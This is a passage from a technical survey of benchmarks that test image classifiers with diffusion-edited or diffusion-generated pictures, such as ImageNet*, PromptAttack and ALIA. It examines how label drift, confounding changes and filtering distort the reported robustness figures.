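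A null edit would measure this second effect, but they report none. The caption background comes closest, since its prompt describes the original scene. Subtracting its 6.63 points as a baseline leaves 7.7 points for colour and 9.5 for texture. This baseline is rough because the program still redraws the whole background.

### Does LANCE change the object?

Malik and colleagues argue that LANCE's 12.33-point drop in accuracy comes from damage to the object, not from the new background. They show pairs of pictures in which the object has changed. To measure the effect, they also masked out the background in both the originals and the LANCE edits, so that the classifiers saw only the object. Average accuracy was 84.35% on the masked originals and 71.57% on the masked edits. This 12.8-point drop is about as large as the one on the unmasked pictures.

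This is good evidence that LANCE changes the object's pixels. It is weaker evidence of lost labels, because it comes from classifiers, which can fail on a damaged object that people would still recognise. Lost labels could explain the whole 12.8 points only if about 15% of the edits had lost theirs. Human raters in LANCE's own study rejected 7% of the labels after background edits, which would explain about 6 of those points, although those edits were made to different photographs.

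Some changes to the object may also be legitimate, such as snow on a dog's back when the new background is a snowy field. If the mask came from the original photograph, it would cut off part of any object that had shifted. Malik and colleagues report the test only for the original images and LANCE, not for ObjectCompose's own images, where it would have shown how well a mask preserves the object.

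### What a mask does not protect

A label can lose its support even when a mask preserves all of the object's pixels. The simplest case is shrinking the object. In a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for classifiers, an animal that fills 5% of the picture covers an area of about 50 by 50 pixels. Many ImageNet animals are dog breeds, and a patch that small may not be enough to tell two similar breeds apart. Li and colleagues write that people can still recognise the animal at this size, but they report no study in which people labelled the edited pictures and no filter that removed bad ones.

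The strongest classifier tested, EfficientNet-L2, was trained with many extra pictures and still matched the label on 92.6% of the pictures in which the animal filled 5% of the picture. At most about 7% of these pictures can therefore have become unrecognisable, unless the classifier sometimes guessed the animal from its habitat. Label drift of 7% would explain less than 7 points of ResNet-50's 21.26-point drop in accuracy, or about a third.

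Li and colleagues checked whether the edited pictures still resemble ImageNet, using FID and two methods that flag unusual inputs. FID was 15.57 for their random backgrounds and 34.99 for an older benchmark that pastes objects onto new backgrounds. These checks help catch artifacts, but they do not involve the label, so a natural-looking photograph of the wrong animal would pass them.

**Mask errors and edges.** The class "black widow" has one of the largest drops in ImageNet-E, at 47 points, and Li and colleagues say objects with tentacles on plain backgrounds are the most vulnerable. A spider's thin legs are easy to leave out of a mask, which could explain some of this drop, though nobody has tested it. In ObjectCompose, textured backgrounds sometimes camouflaged the object, so Malik and colleagues enlarged the masks slightly. The larger mask keeps the outline visible, but it also keeps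 a rim of the old background, which may be a generator artifact that classifiers react to.

**A second copy of the object.** Malik and colleagues provide the best evidence on this fault, although they collected it for another purpose. They hid the object in each picture and used seven CLIP models to classify what was left. They also ran FastSAM again on the edited pictures and compared its masks with the original ones using intersection over union, the area that two masks share divided by the area they cover together.

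| Background | CLIP, object visible | CLIP, object hidden | Pictures with mask agreement of 0.8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.12% | 20.10% | |
| Class name | 82.92% | 34.59% | 64.92% |
| Caption | 72.22% | 24.62% | 69.56% |
| Colour | 61.18% | 6.34% | 89.65% |
| Texture | 59.79% | 5.98% | 91.02% |

When the prompt contains the class name, the background alone is enough for a correct answer in over a third of the pictures, far more often than with the original backgrounds. The shape of the hidden area cannot explain this, because with the same shapes, colour and texture backgrounds are enough only about 6% of the time. The generator seems to paint the class, or parts of it, outside the mask. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that the class name can make small objects spread beyond their original shape, but they attribute the poor mask agreement to failures of FastSAM. A second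 or enlarged object would better explain why agreement is worst for class names, which produce the easiest backgrounds for the classifiers.

A second copy of the object leaves the label correct but makes the picture easier to classify, which could explain why CLIP scores almost 4 points higher on these pictures than on the originals. Malik and colleagues suggest that CLIP scores higher because the generator uses the same kind of text encoder. Both explanations could be true, and either would mean that the benchmark overstates how well CLIP copes with a new background.

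If the new background contains an object from a different ImageNet class, a classifier that names that object is marked wrong for a correct answer. This is not strictly label drift, because the original label still holds, but it lowers the score in the same way. In one of ImageNet-E's more complex backgrounds, a classifier changed its answer from "night snake" to "spider web", which was reasonable if the generated texture looked like a web. Li and colleagues also tried a leopard pattern as a background, which lowered ResNet-50's score by 35.5 points, and "leopard" is an ImageNet class. The risk is greatest with adversarial backgrounds, because the object is fixed and adding features of another class to the background is an effective way to make a classifier fail.

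Malik and colleagues looked for unwanted objects in the new backgrounds. The accuracy of EVA-CLIP, a large CLIP-type model, fell from 95.84% to 88.33% on colour backgrounds. It rose to 92.95% when they added a description of the background to the text that the model compares with the picture, as in "a photo of a fish in the vivid colorful background". They conclude that unwanted objects did not cause the loss. They also looked through misclassified pictures and found confusing patterns more often than unwanted objects.

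The conclusion is plausible for plain-colour backgrounds, which are unlikely to contain another object. But if only the correct class received the longer description, that class had an advantage over the others. Inspecting only the errors also misses images where a second copy of the object helped the model classify correctly. Neither ImageNet-E nor ObjectCompose reports a label-consistency rate.

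**Classes that depend on their surroundings.** Malik and colleagues removed photographs labelled "mountain tent" because the mountain may belong to the background. For ImageNet classes such as "lakeside", the surroundings are the labelled object, so no mask can separate the two. LANCE's "space bar" would also be difficult. A mask would preserve every pixel of the key, but without the keyboard, people might see only a strip of plastic.

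### Keeping a label for every pixel (Pascal-EA)

Semantic segmentation assigns a class to every pixel rather than one label to the whole picture, as classification does, so an edit that moves an outline by a few pixels makes part of the label map wrong. In *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) built two benchmarks that reuse the maps of existing photographs, Pascal-EA from the Pascal VOC dataset and COCO-EA from COCO-Stuff. The edits change an object's colour, material, size or position, or the weather or style of the whole picture.

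For a change of colour or material, the program rewrites the caption and edits the picture through the attention maps, as LANCE does, but it adds a penalty:

penalty = (1 − average share of attention that the edited words receive inside the mask)²

At each step the program adjusts the picture to lower this penalty, which concentrates the edit on the object. It then restores the original content outside the mask. ControlNet, an add-on that makes a diffusion model follow a given layout, uses the segmentation map to keep the object's shape.

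When the program moves or shrinks an object, it makes the same change to the map. It then repaints only the area that the object has uncovered, while ImageNet-E erases the whole object first. Yin and colleagues scored edited and original pictures on how unusual they were as inputs, then measured how far the two sets of scores overlapped. For changes of size, the overlap was 92.3% with their method and 83.7% with ImageNet-E's.

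The program filters the results twice. It first discards whole pictures with low CLIP similarity, using the directional score from LANCE and two simpler ones. It then removes single pixels from the scoring with the help of a surrogate, a segmentation model trained on real photographs. With L for the surrogate's average loss on a class in real photographs, a pixel of that class stays in the test only if

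L / 2 ≤ loss on this pixel ≤ 2 × L

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the surrogate gives the correct class. If L is 0.2, the rule, taken literally, keeps a pixel only when that probability is between about 67% and 90%. It therefore drops pixels the surrogate gets wrong as well as those it classifies correctly with very high confidence. The removed areas that Yin and colleagues show are mostly object boundaries and failed or nonsensical regions, so the filter may be less strict in practice. Still, the rule does not distinguish pixels that have a high loss because the map is wrong from those that have a high loss because the edit is valid but difficult.

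After the automatic filters, people chose the best pictures by hand and excluded those of animals and humans facing the camera, whose faces the generator often distorts. The main article does not give the share of edits that were kept and refers to a supplement for details of the cleaning.

In their score, Yin and colleagues also use accuracy on null edits as the baseline for changes of appearance. They make each null edit by adding noise to a photograph and removing it with the caption unchanged. Across 13 models, the mean intersection over union on Pascal-EA is 84.43% for the originals and 83.19% for the null edits. It falls to 80.47% with new colours, 79.64% with new weather, 76.15% with new styles and 60.04% with new materials.

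The process alone thus accounts for 1.2 points of the drop, and a new material accounts for another 23. Some of those 23 points may come from a confounding change. Yin and colleagues note that an object edited to look like wood may also turn brown, so a test of material can partly become a test of colour even when every pixel still has the right label.

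## When the generator changes more than was asked (ImageNet*)

An object that turns brown when it turns to wood is a fairly mild confounding shift. Vendrow and colleagues found a much larger one in pictures that clearly showed the intended object. To test how well a ResNet-50 with ordinary ImageNet training recognises a plate in the grass, they gave Stable Diffusion the prompt "a photo of a plate in the grass". The classifier got only 2% of the pictures right.

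### Why the plates failed

The grass had little to do with it. Almost all the plates Stable Diffusion generated were empty, unlike ImageNet's, even when the prompt was just "a photo of a plate". To separate the effect of the grass from that of the empty plates, Vendrow and colleagues used ImageNet*, their system for generating images that resemble ImageNet's photographs of each class.

| Pictures | Food on the plate | Grass requested | Accuracy |
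|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet*, plain | usually | no | 90% |
| ImageNet*, in the grass | usually | yes | 75% |
| ImageNet*, empty plates | no | no | 6% |
| Stable Diffusion, in the grass | almost never | yes | 2% |

Grass alone lowers accuracy by 15 points, and emptiness alone lowers it by 84. Attributing the whole drop from 90% to 2% to grass would overstate its effect by 73 points.

The 6% also comes from generated images, so the word "empty" could in principle have changed something else in them too. To check, Vendrow and colleagues photographed real plates with and without food, on a table and in the grass, and ran ResNet-50 on the photographs. They report that the results confirm emptiness as the cause. This evidence consists of predictions for individual photographs, so it supports the direction of the effect more than its size. But the photographs have no generator artifacts, and the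 four combinations vary food and grass separately, which the original prompt did not.

A label check would not have caught the problem. Every picture shows a plate, so a person checking the label would confirm it. Nothing in the text "a photo of a plate" would lead a CLIP filter that compares the picture with it to score a full plate higher than an empty one. In the calculation of false drops, r is zero here, so label drift contributes nothing to the error.

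WordNet has several entries for "plate", and ImageNet uses the one that means a main course served on a plate. By that definition an empty plate does not belong to the class, so pictures of one would count as label drift. Vendrow and colleagues treat the class as the piece of crockery, as almost any rater who saw only the word would, so the check would still pass the pictures. But the WordNet definition makes the classifier's errors easier to understand. The classifier's accuracy also fell steeply on ImageNet* pictures of a "plate with blueberries", which show food but not really a main course.

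Image search can produce the same fault. When Vendrow and colleagues searched Bing for "plate with utensils", they again got almost only empty plates. Shirali and Hardt offer an explanation for such mismatches in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*. They studied LAIONet, a recreation of ImageNet made by selecting images from LAION, a huge collection of captioned web images, using only their captions. Models trained on ImageNet do significantly worse on LAIONet. A caption records only part of what a picture shows, so selecting by caption cannot favour pictures that look typical of the class. ImageNet's builders looked at the pictures and could favour typical ones, which left the dataset with stereotypical and overly simple images. A prompt with only the class name gives a generator just as little information about what ImageNet's pictures look like.

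### Learning a word for each class

ImageNet* replaces the class name in the prompt with a new word that stands for the class as it appears in ImageNet. Textual inversion learns a vector for this word by fitting it to a whole set of photographs. This differs from the inversion in LANCE, which estimates the noise behind a single photograph.

The program adds an invented word, S, to the generator's vocabulary and gives it a vector v. It takes a training photograph of the class, mixes in noise, and has the network estimate that noise with a prompt such as "a photo of a S". It then adjusts v, and nothing else, to reduce

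‖added noise − estimated noise‖²

The generator's original training minimised this same quantity by changing the network's weights, which stay fixed here. Vendrow and colleagues ran 3,000 such steps for each class and published the 1,000 resulting vectors. A user can put one into any prompt, such as "a photo of a S in the grass".

Because the network does not change, "in the grass" should mean what it meant before. DreamBooth, an alternative, retrains the whole generator on the new pictures. Vendrow and colleagues expect it to adapt more closely to a class, but think it may damage concepts the generator has already learned. That would be a serious problem for a robustness benchmark, because the generator relies on its earlier training to produce the intended shift.

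The learned words help most where a class name is vague or gives the generator little information. With class names alone, Stable Diffusion generated a different subspecies of wolf from the one in ImageNet and put the wrong kind of columns under arch bridges. The ImageNet* images were closer to ImageNet's in both cases. Vendrow and colleagues also learned words for a dataset of aircraft, with classes such as "E-170", and started each vector from the word "airplane" because the generator might handle the real names badly. Textual inversion should also prevent some label drift, since a vector fitted to photographs of construction cranes is unlikely to produce the bird.

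However, the method doesn't separate the object from the rest of the photograph. Anything that recurs in the training pictures can make the noise easier to estimate, so the vector may come to represent it. This is why food appeared on the plates although no prompt mentioned it. The vector can also capture the usual camera angle, zoom and background.

The method is meant to capture how a class usually looks, which suits a plain picture of the class but can cause problems when the intended shift is a new background. Dog sleds, for instance, usually appear with dogs and snow. A learned word for "dog sled" might add snow to a picture that should show only grass, making the classifier look more robust than it is. The word might even represent the dogs and snow better than the sled, so that the sled is missing from the picture. Vendrow and colleagues do not measure how often the usual background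 remains when the prompt specifies a different one. In their plate example, however, the word "empty" removed the food, which suggests that explicit words can override these associations.

Matching ImageNet this closely also narrows what the benchmark measures. The 75% is an estimate for plates that look like ImageNet's but are in the grass. The 6% is more useful to someone who wants to use the classifier in a kitchen, where many plates are empty. The 2% also reflected a real weakness with empty plates, which the prompt made look like a weakness with grass.

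### What the CLIP filters remove

Using the learned word does not guarantee that a picture shows the object or the shift, so ImageNet* keeps only pictures that pass two filters. One computes the picture's CLIP similarity to "a photo of a [class]", and the other its similarity to "a photo [shift]", such as "a photo in the grass". The class caption uses the ordinary class name because CLIP has no representation of the learned word. For drawings and other styles, the class caption omits "a photo of".

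The threshold for the class is set so that a fifth of real photographs would fail it. To set the threshold for the shift, Vendrow and colleagues sorted the generated pictures by similarity, looked at a few around each of several fixed percentiles, and chose the lowest percentile at which all of those pictures showed the shift. A few pictures are weak evidence for a cutoff. If only 80% of the pictures near a percentile showed the shift, five chosen at random would all show it about a third of the time.

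There are 23 shifts, with 50,000 pictures for each, or 50 per class. The share that passes both filters varies widely:

| Shift | Threshold for the shift | Share passing both filters |
|---|---|---|
| In bright sunlight | 0.124 | 89.9% |
| On the rocks | 0.124 | 76.6% |
| In the snow | 0.160 | 73.2% |
| Oil painting | 0.214 | 67.2% |
| At night | 0.147 | 61.1% |
| In the rain | 0.173 | 48.3% |
| Orange | 0.216 | 41.0% |
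| Embroidery | 0.259 | 33.0% |
| With a person | 0.181 | 29.9% |

The two filters together rejected 70.1% of the pictures meant to include a person, but a rejected picture has not necessarily drifted from its label. Some may lack the object, some may lack the person, and some may show both but match "a photo of a plate" poorly because the person takes up most of the frame.

The figure for bright sunlight shows a different problem. Since 89.9% of those pictures passed both filters, at least that share passed the class filter, which only about 80% of real photographs would pass. Generated pictures are unlikely to show the right class more reliably than ImageNet's own validation photographs. They may show it more obviously, or CLIP may score them higher because of the shared text encoder. In either case, the threshold is easier for generated pictures to pass than the calibration on real ones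 suggests.

Vendrow and colleagues used the same similarities to compare ImageNet* with pictures from Bing and from LAION. ImageNet* matched both the class captions and the shift captions better than the pictures from either source did. The shared text encoder is a reason to be cautious about this result as well.

Vendrow and colleagues released all the pictures, with a file that marks which ones the filters reject. Anyone could therefore check the filters further by labeling a few hundred pictures from each group and estimating how many valid pictures the filters discard and how many drifted ones they let through.

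### Real photographs as a yardstick for raters

Vendrow and colleagues also recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker saw a grid of 48 pictures with a single label and marked every picture that fitted it. In one task the label was an ImageNet class such as "golden retriever", and in the other it was a shift such as "on the beach". The pictures came from ImageNet* or from Bing, with real ImageNet photographs added as a control. Five workers marked each grid, and a picture's selection frequency is the share of them who marked it.

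Workers selected ImageNet* pictures more often than Bing's, both for the class and for the shift. Filtering raised the rate at which they selected ImageNet* pictures in both tasks. This is better evidence for the filters than any CLIP score, because the workers judged the pictures independently of CLIP. It shows that the filters remove poor pictures at a higher rate than good ones, but not how many good ones they remove.

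A selection frequency means little without the real photographs beside it. Workers overlook pictures in a grid of 48, and many of them cannot tell one breed of terrier from another. These mistakes lower the figure for generated pictures, but they lower it for real photographs too. Suppose workers mark 81% of the generated pictures for their class. Taken alone, this suggests that 19% have lost their label. If the same workers mark only 90% of the real photographs, a better estimate is

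share still valid ≈ 81% / 90% = 90%

and the estimated loss falls from 19% to 10%. The calculation assumes that workers miss a valid generated picture as often as a valid photograph, and that they never mark a wrong one. LANCE's study had no such control, so nobody can make this correction to its 95%.

In the task about shifts, the photographs are useful because they usually don't show the shift. For example, few ImageNet photographs of golden retrievers show a beach. If workers often mark these photographs as beach pictures, they are marking too freely, and their answers for the generated pictures are less reliable.

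ImageNet's photographs set a somewhat strict standard for comparison. People had already accepted each one as an example of its class, and if Shirali and Hardt are right, these photographs are more typical of their classes than most pictures are. An unusual generated picture may therefore compare poorly with them even if its label is still correct.

A selection frequency also differs slightly from a label-consistency rate. An average of 80% could mean that all five workers marked four pictures out of five and nobody marked the fifth, which would point to 20% drift. It could also mean that four of the five workers marked each picture, in which case every label might be right. Telling these cases apart requires each picture's frequency as well as the average.

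### Comparing with unshifted pictures from the same generator

The 90% for plain plates in the first table also comes from generated pictures. Vendrow and colleagues made a base set with the prompt "a photo of a S", which requests no shift, and measured every drop relative to that set. The base set serves the purpose of a null edit, since the benchmark has no source photographs to edit or reconstruct.

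A comparison with real photographs would mix two things together:

real accuracy − shifted accuracy = (real accuracy − base accuracy) + (base accuracy − shifted accuracy)

The first bracket is the part of the drop that comes from using generated pictures at all, and only the second comes from the shift. The first can be large. In *Diversity and Diffusion*, it was still 8.6 points with the better descriptions. If a benchmark generated the same kind of pictures with beach backgrounds and compared the results with those on photographs, that part of the drop would not be due to the backgrounds.

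Comparing against the base set cancels out whatever the generator does in every picture of a class, including artifacts, a slightly wrong breed and any label drift that happens with or without the shift. This comparison would even have exposed the fault in the first test of plates. Vendrow and colleagues report that accuracy on Stable Diffusion's plates was low whatever shift they asked for, so a comparison with plain plates from the same generator would not have led anyone to attribute the failures to grass. But it could not have measured the effect of grass, because a classifier that already fails on nearly every plain plate can barely get worse. Textual inversion solves this by raising accuracy on plain plates to 90%.

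Vendrow and colleagues also keep the mix of classes equal, which avoids the imbalance that affected LANCE's figures. The filters leave very different numbers of pictures per class, so the team excludes any class with fewer than five pictures left for a given shift. They average the accuracy over the remaining classes and compare it with the average for the same classes in the base set. But each shift covers its own selection of classes, so the accuracy drops for two shifts are not strictly comparable. The excluded classes are probably also the hardest for the generator to combine with the shift.

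Accuracy figures for single classes are still rough. An accuracy of 75% has a standard error of about 6 percentage points with 50 pictures and about 11 with 15 pictures, the average number left per class for pictures with a person.

For each shift, Vendrow and colleagues also plotted many models' accuracy on the base set against their accuracy on the shifted pictures and fitted a line. A slope of 1 means a model scoring one point higher on the base set also scores one point higher under the shift. "In the water" and "studio lighting" cause similar average drops, but the slope for water is steeper, so an improvement on the base set comes with a larger improvement under the water shift than under studio lighting. Lighting shifts generally have lower slopes than background shifts, and colour shifts are in between.

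Label drift can flatten such a line. If a share r of the shifted pictures no longer shows the labeled class and every model gets those wrong, each model's shifted accuracy is multiplied by 1 − r, and so is the slope. Drift of 10% that occurs only under the shift would turn a slope of 1.0 into 0.9. Drift probably doesn't explain the result for lighting, since changing the light seems less likely to remove an object than changing the background. A benchmark that ranks shifts by slope would still need a label-consistency rate for each shift to rule out drift as the cause.

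Comparing with the base set does not remove the effect of a change that appears only in the shifted images. Plates in the grass may be further from the camera than plates on a table, or hold picnic food instead of dinners. Any effect of these differences would be included in the 15 points attributed to grass. Raters could check for them by recording the plate's size in the image and the kind of food in both sets.

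## When a new context changes the fine-grained class (PromptAttack)

The plates in the grass were still plates, so their label was still correct. But when two classes look alike, a new context can change an object enough that it belongs to the other class. Minivans resemble several other classes, including pickups, police vans and snowplows, and Metzen and colleagues searched for conditions under which classifiers confuse minivans with these classes. Their method, PromptAttack, combines several conditions in one prompt, while ImageNet* tests one shift at a time.

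### Searching for the worst combination

The search starts from lists of attributes. For minivans, the lists contain four viewpoints, four sizes, thirteen colours, six kinds of weather and fifteen backgrounds, counting a neutral value in each. These give 18,720 combinations, which Metzen and colleagues call subgroups. The program tests 1,230 of them, chosen so that every combination of values for any three attributes occurs at least once. This is close to the minimum, since colour, weather and background alone have 13 × 6 × 15 = 1,170 combinations.

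For each subgroup the program writes a prompt, such as "rear view of small orange minivan in front of snowy forest", and Stable Diffusion draws 16 images. The word "minivan" gets 1.5 times its normal weight in the text encoding, which makes the generator draw the object more reliably. The classifier under test then gives each image a probability for "minivan", and the loss of the image is

loss = 1 − probability of "minivan"

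The program ranks the subgroups by their median loss. It also ranks them by the median probability of a wrong class, such as "snowplow", to show what a classifier mistakes minivans for.

Metzen and colleagues tested five classifiers trained on ImageNet. All five classified images generated from a neutral prompt as minivans with very high confidence. The table gives some of the worst subgroups for individual classifiers.

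| Wrong class | Classifier | Worst subgroup | Median probability of the wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snowplow | VGG16 | rear, small, orange, snowy forest | 0.317 |
| Snowplow | ConvNeXt-B | front, huge, purple, snowy field | 0.129 |
| Pickup | ViT-L/32 | front, sunny, people | 0.328 |
| Pickup | ConvNeXt-B | front, sunny, people | 0.270 |
| Police van | ResNet-50 | front, large, green, lightning, house | 0.323 |
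| Police van | ConvNeXt-B | front, black, rainy street | 0.140 |

The snowplow errors depend on several attributes at once. Another of the five models, ViT-B/16, still recognised the minivans when only one attribute changed, but it called 300 of 1,000 images snowplows when all of them changed. Metzen and colleagues suggest that snowplows are orange or in front of snowy forests more often than minivans are, and that a view from behind hides the fact that the minivan has no plow.

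### Whether the classifier or the picture is wrong

A high loss could also mean that the generator drew a snowplow. Metzen and colleagues give two reasons to think the classifiers were wrong in this case. First, VGG16 classified 25% of the images generated for the orange minivan as snowplows, but ConvNeXt-B did so for only 1% of the same images. Second, the researchers searched LAION for real photographs that matched the prompt and chose 16 by hand. VGG16 and ResNet-50 misclassified eight of them as snowplows, and ConvNeXt-B misclassified six.

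The photographs strengthen the first argument. ConvNeXt-B predicted "snowplow" for six real minivans, so it would probably have predicted it for more than 1% of the generated images if many of them had shown a plow. If it had rarely predicted that class at all, it might have been a poor check on what the generated images show. Sixteen photographs are too few to tell how common the error is (the 95% interval for six out of 16 runs from about 18% to 61%), but they show that it occurs on real images.

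The pickup errors are harder to attribute. Four of the five classifiers, including ConvNeXt-B, have the same worst subgroup for "pickup", so there is no obvious classifier to check the others against. The four may share a weakness, or the vehicles in these images may look like pickups. Metzen and colleagues don't report searching for matching photographs in this case. They note that the people in the prompt are often missing from the images, and that the generator usually rendered "lightning" in the police van prompt as a brightly lit scene. So even if the classifiers are wrong, their errors often don't occur under the conditions the prompts describe.

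Metzen and colleagues also used CLIP to check how well the generator follows such prompts. In a simpler test with cars, CLIP assigned about 89% of the images to the requested combination of colour, background and type of car (van, SUV, sedan or cabriolet), and at least 85% in every subgroup. Some of the rest may show the wrong type of car, and CLIP may have misclassified others. These figures don't measure how often the minivan images match their label.

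### Baseline risk

Metzen and colleagues define a systematic error in a way that allows for doubtful pictures. The risk of a classifier on a subgroup is its average loss over the images in that subgroup. The baseline risk is the average loss of an ideal observer, who knows how probable each class is given the picture. Then

systematic error = risk of the classifier − baseline risk

Suppose fog hides so much of a vehicle that it could be a minivan or a pickup, and that 70% of such pictures show a minivan and 30% a pickup. An observer does best by always answering "minivan", which is wrong for 30% of them. If a classifier is wrong for 35% of these pictures, only 5 percentage points of its error are avoidable.

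Nobody knows the true probabilities, so Metzen and colleagues rely on their choice of non-overlapping classes to keep the baseline risk close to zero, and use the classifier's risk as the measure of systematic error. They excluded the classes closest to "minivan" in WordNet because these might look very similar to a minivan, and kept eleven that are one step further away.

This is the formal version of the assumption that labels remain correct after generation. If a share r of the images shows something other than a minivan, the baseline risk, measured as an error rate, is r instead of zero, for the same reason that a perfect model scores only 1 − r on a benchmark with drift. PromptAttack would count r as part of the classifier's error.

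Choosing distinct classes means that a careful observer will rarely mistake a real minivan for a real snowplow, but it can't ensure that the generator draws a minivan when prompted for one. Even the chosen classes overlap somewhat, since a police force may well use minivans.

The assumption is easier to accept in another experiment by Metzen and colleagues, because an ideal observer has no doubt that a picture shows a person if it does show one. They tested whether classifiers mistake people for apes, a demeaning error that image software has made before. They generated pictures of people and restricted the classifiers to the human and ape classes. For one subgroup, old African men with long hair, a classifier chose "ape" for up to 25% of the pictures. They add that the generated men look rather alike, so the error probably affects a narrower group than the prompt describes.

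### What the median can and cannot correct

Even with careful prompts, some images will be out-of-class. Metzen and colleagues rank subgroups by median loss instead of mean loss so that a few of these images do not determine a subgroup's rank. The made-up losses below show the effect for a subgroup of ten images and a classifier that handles real minivans well.

| Drifted images | Losses in ascending order | Mean | Median |
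|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.05, 0.06, 0.07, 0.08, 0.09, 0.10 | 0.059 | 0.055 |
| 2 | 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.05, 0.06, 0.07, 0.08, 0.98, 0.99 | 0.237 | 0.055 |
| 6 | 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.94, 0.95, 0.96, 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 | 0.593 | 0.945 |

The median of ten values is halfway between the fifth and the sixth. Two drifted images quadruple the mean but don't change either middle value. With six drifted images, both middle values come from drifted images, and the median is further from the true value than the mean is.

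If each image had an independent 10% chance of drifting, fewer than one in 10,000 subgroups of 16 images would contain eight or more drifted ones. But the 16 images share a prompt, so if the words "in front of people" lead the generator to draw a different kind of vehicle once, they will probably do so repeatedly. A few such prompts among the 1,230 would rank at the top, so the subgroups that PromptAttack reports are more likely to have drifted than the average subgroup.

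Metzen and colleagues say that adjusting the weight of the class name was enough to prevent such false alarms in their experiments. Confirming this would take little work, since only the top-ranked subgroups matter and each has 16 images.

The median also hides real errors if they affect fewer than half of the images. If the program had recorded only whether each answer was right, the median would have been zero despite VGG16's 25% snowplow error rate. The subgroup stands out because the program uses probabilities, and VGG16 gave "snowplow" a probability of about 0.32 on a typical image, even when it did not choose that class.

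### Why similar classes are most exposed

The minivan experiment avoids the closest classes, but many ImageNet classes are dog breeds or other animals with several close relatives among the other classes. A throat patch or the shape of a beak may separate two of them, and a generator can change either feature without making the picture look wrong.

*Discriminative Class Tokens for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Schwartz, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2023) measured how often classifiers trained on real photographs recognise Stable Diffusion's pictures of different kinds of classes. Stable Diffusion generated 100 pictures per class from the class name.

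| Classes | Correct class ranked first | Correct class in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 70.5% | 89.7% |
| 200 bird species (CUB) | 39.7% | 73.3% |
| 50 species of many kinds (iNaturalist) | 14.1% | 28.7% |

Some of the failures are classifier errors rather than label drift. The classifier for the last row has to choose among 10,000 species, and it makes mistakes on real photographs too. But for the birds, the right species is often in the top five without being first, as one would expect if the generator drew roughly the right kind of bird with some details wrong.

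Schwartz and colleagues tried to correct such details by learning an extra word for each class. Textual inversion fits its word to photographs, whereas their program generates pictures and adjusts the word until a classifier recognises the class in them. This raised the accuracy of that guiding classifier on the birds from 39.7% to 57.9%. On the 179 species that the two datasets share, the accuracy of a different classifier, trained on iNaturalist, rose only from 28.5% to 32.8%. The second classifier has a harder task, but the gap suggests that some of the improvement came from features that only the guiding classifier responds to, so a classifier that helped make the pictures may not be reliable for checking their labels.

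The extra words also revealed that the classifier had learned to associate some classes with their surroundings. For "American lobster", the adjusted pictures showed a lobster on a plate. Schwartz and colleagues then checked ImageNet's training photographs by hand. Of those they examined for this class, 55% showed a plate and a lobster ready to eat. For "horizontal bar", 95% included an athlete. They warn that the adjusted pictures may reflect only one of several solutions their program could have reached.

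The 55% shows why a new context is risky for this class, though it describes photographs and doesn't directly measure how often a generated lobster drifts. Suppose a benchmark prompt specifies an American lobster on the seabed. If most of its training images of this species show it on plates, the generator might draw the spiny lobster instead, which lacks the large claws and is a separate ImageNet class. The picture would look natural, and most people would accept it as a lobster.

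Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *Canonical Latent Representations in Conditional Diffusion Models* that diffusion models do store such surroundings together with the class. They inverted a photograph of a tench, a freshwater fish that often appears in ImageNet in the hands of an angler. Keeping the class fixed, they then looked for small changes to the noisy picture that most affect the network's internal features. Such a change altered the angler but barely changed the fish. When they removed the directions of these changes and ran the generator forwards again, they got a tench with little else in the picture.

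The result is encouraging for edits because it suggests that one can often separate the animal from its context inside the generator. Xu and colleagues also used these stripped-down pictures to help train a classifier. With random backgrounds, its accuracy was 83.6%, compared with 81.1% for ordinary training and 82.6% for the same training with normally generated pictures. So removing the context had a small effect of its own. Xu and colleagues did not test whether a species stays the same in a new setting, and their method sometimes produces visible artifacts.

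**A new context can make the class harder to identify.** For closely related species, the baseline risk may not be negligible even in real photographs. Some small sparrows are hard to tell apart in a picture, and the bird's location is part of the evidence. Suppose an ideal observer misclassifies 2% of close-ups of a sparrow on a branch and 15% of pictures of it far away on the roof of a car. If a classifier's error rate rises from 10% to 25%, the benchmark shows a loss of 15 points. The classifier's excess error over the ideal observer rises from 8 to 10 points, so only 2 of the 15 points are due to a weakness of the classifier.

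### Filtering by a classifier's confidence (ALIA)

Dunlap, Umino and colleagues (2023), in *Diversify Your Vision Datasets with Automatic Diffusion-Based Augmentation*, tried to automatically detect edits that damage fine-grained classes. Their program, ALIA, makes extra training pictures from existing photographs. It captions the photographs, uses GPT-4 to condense the captions into fewer than ten settings, such as "perched on a fence", and edits the photographs to match those settings.

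They found three kinds of failed edit. The picture may no longer resemble the original at all, it may barely change, or the edit may damage the features that define the class. To catch the first kind, they check that CLIP scores the picture as a better match for "a photo of a bird" than for descriptions such as "a photo of an object" or "a photo of a scene". Any bird passes this test, so the test cannot detect a change of species.

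For the other two they use a classifier trained on the original photographs. For each class, they average the probability that this classifier gives the correct label on the training photographs. This average is the threshold t for the class, and the program discards an edited picture if

probability of the predicted class ≥ t for that class

If the classifier confidently predicts the labeled class, the edit has probably changed too little to be useful, and if it confidently predicts another class, the edit has probably changed the species. Suppose the threshold for one oriole species is 0.85. The program discards an edited picture labeled as another species if the classifier gives this oriole a probability of 0.92, but keeps it if the probability is 0.60, although the bird may no longer match its label in either case.

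The filter can keep mislabeled pictures and discard correct ones. If an edit turns a bird into a species outside the dataset, the classifier may predict a class with low confidence, and then the picture stays. A correct picture may be discarded because the classifier relies on the background. In the Waterbirds dataset, for instance, all the land birds in the training photographs appear on land. If an edit puts one on water, the classifier may predict "waterbird" with high confidence, and the program discards a valid picture of the kind it was meant to add.

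Dunlap and colleagues trained new classifiers on the edited pictures, with and without the two filters, and measured how well they did. They report the average and spread over three runs.

| Dataset | Without filters | With both filters |
|---|---|---|
| Camera-trap animals (iWildCam) | 82.57% ± 2.19 | 84.87% ± 1.92 |
| Birds (CUB) | 71.25% ± 0.86 | 72.70% ± 0.10 |
| Waterbirds | 70.22% ± 0.53 | 71.40% ± 1.85 |

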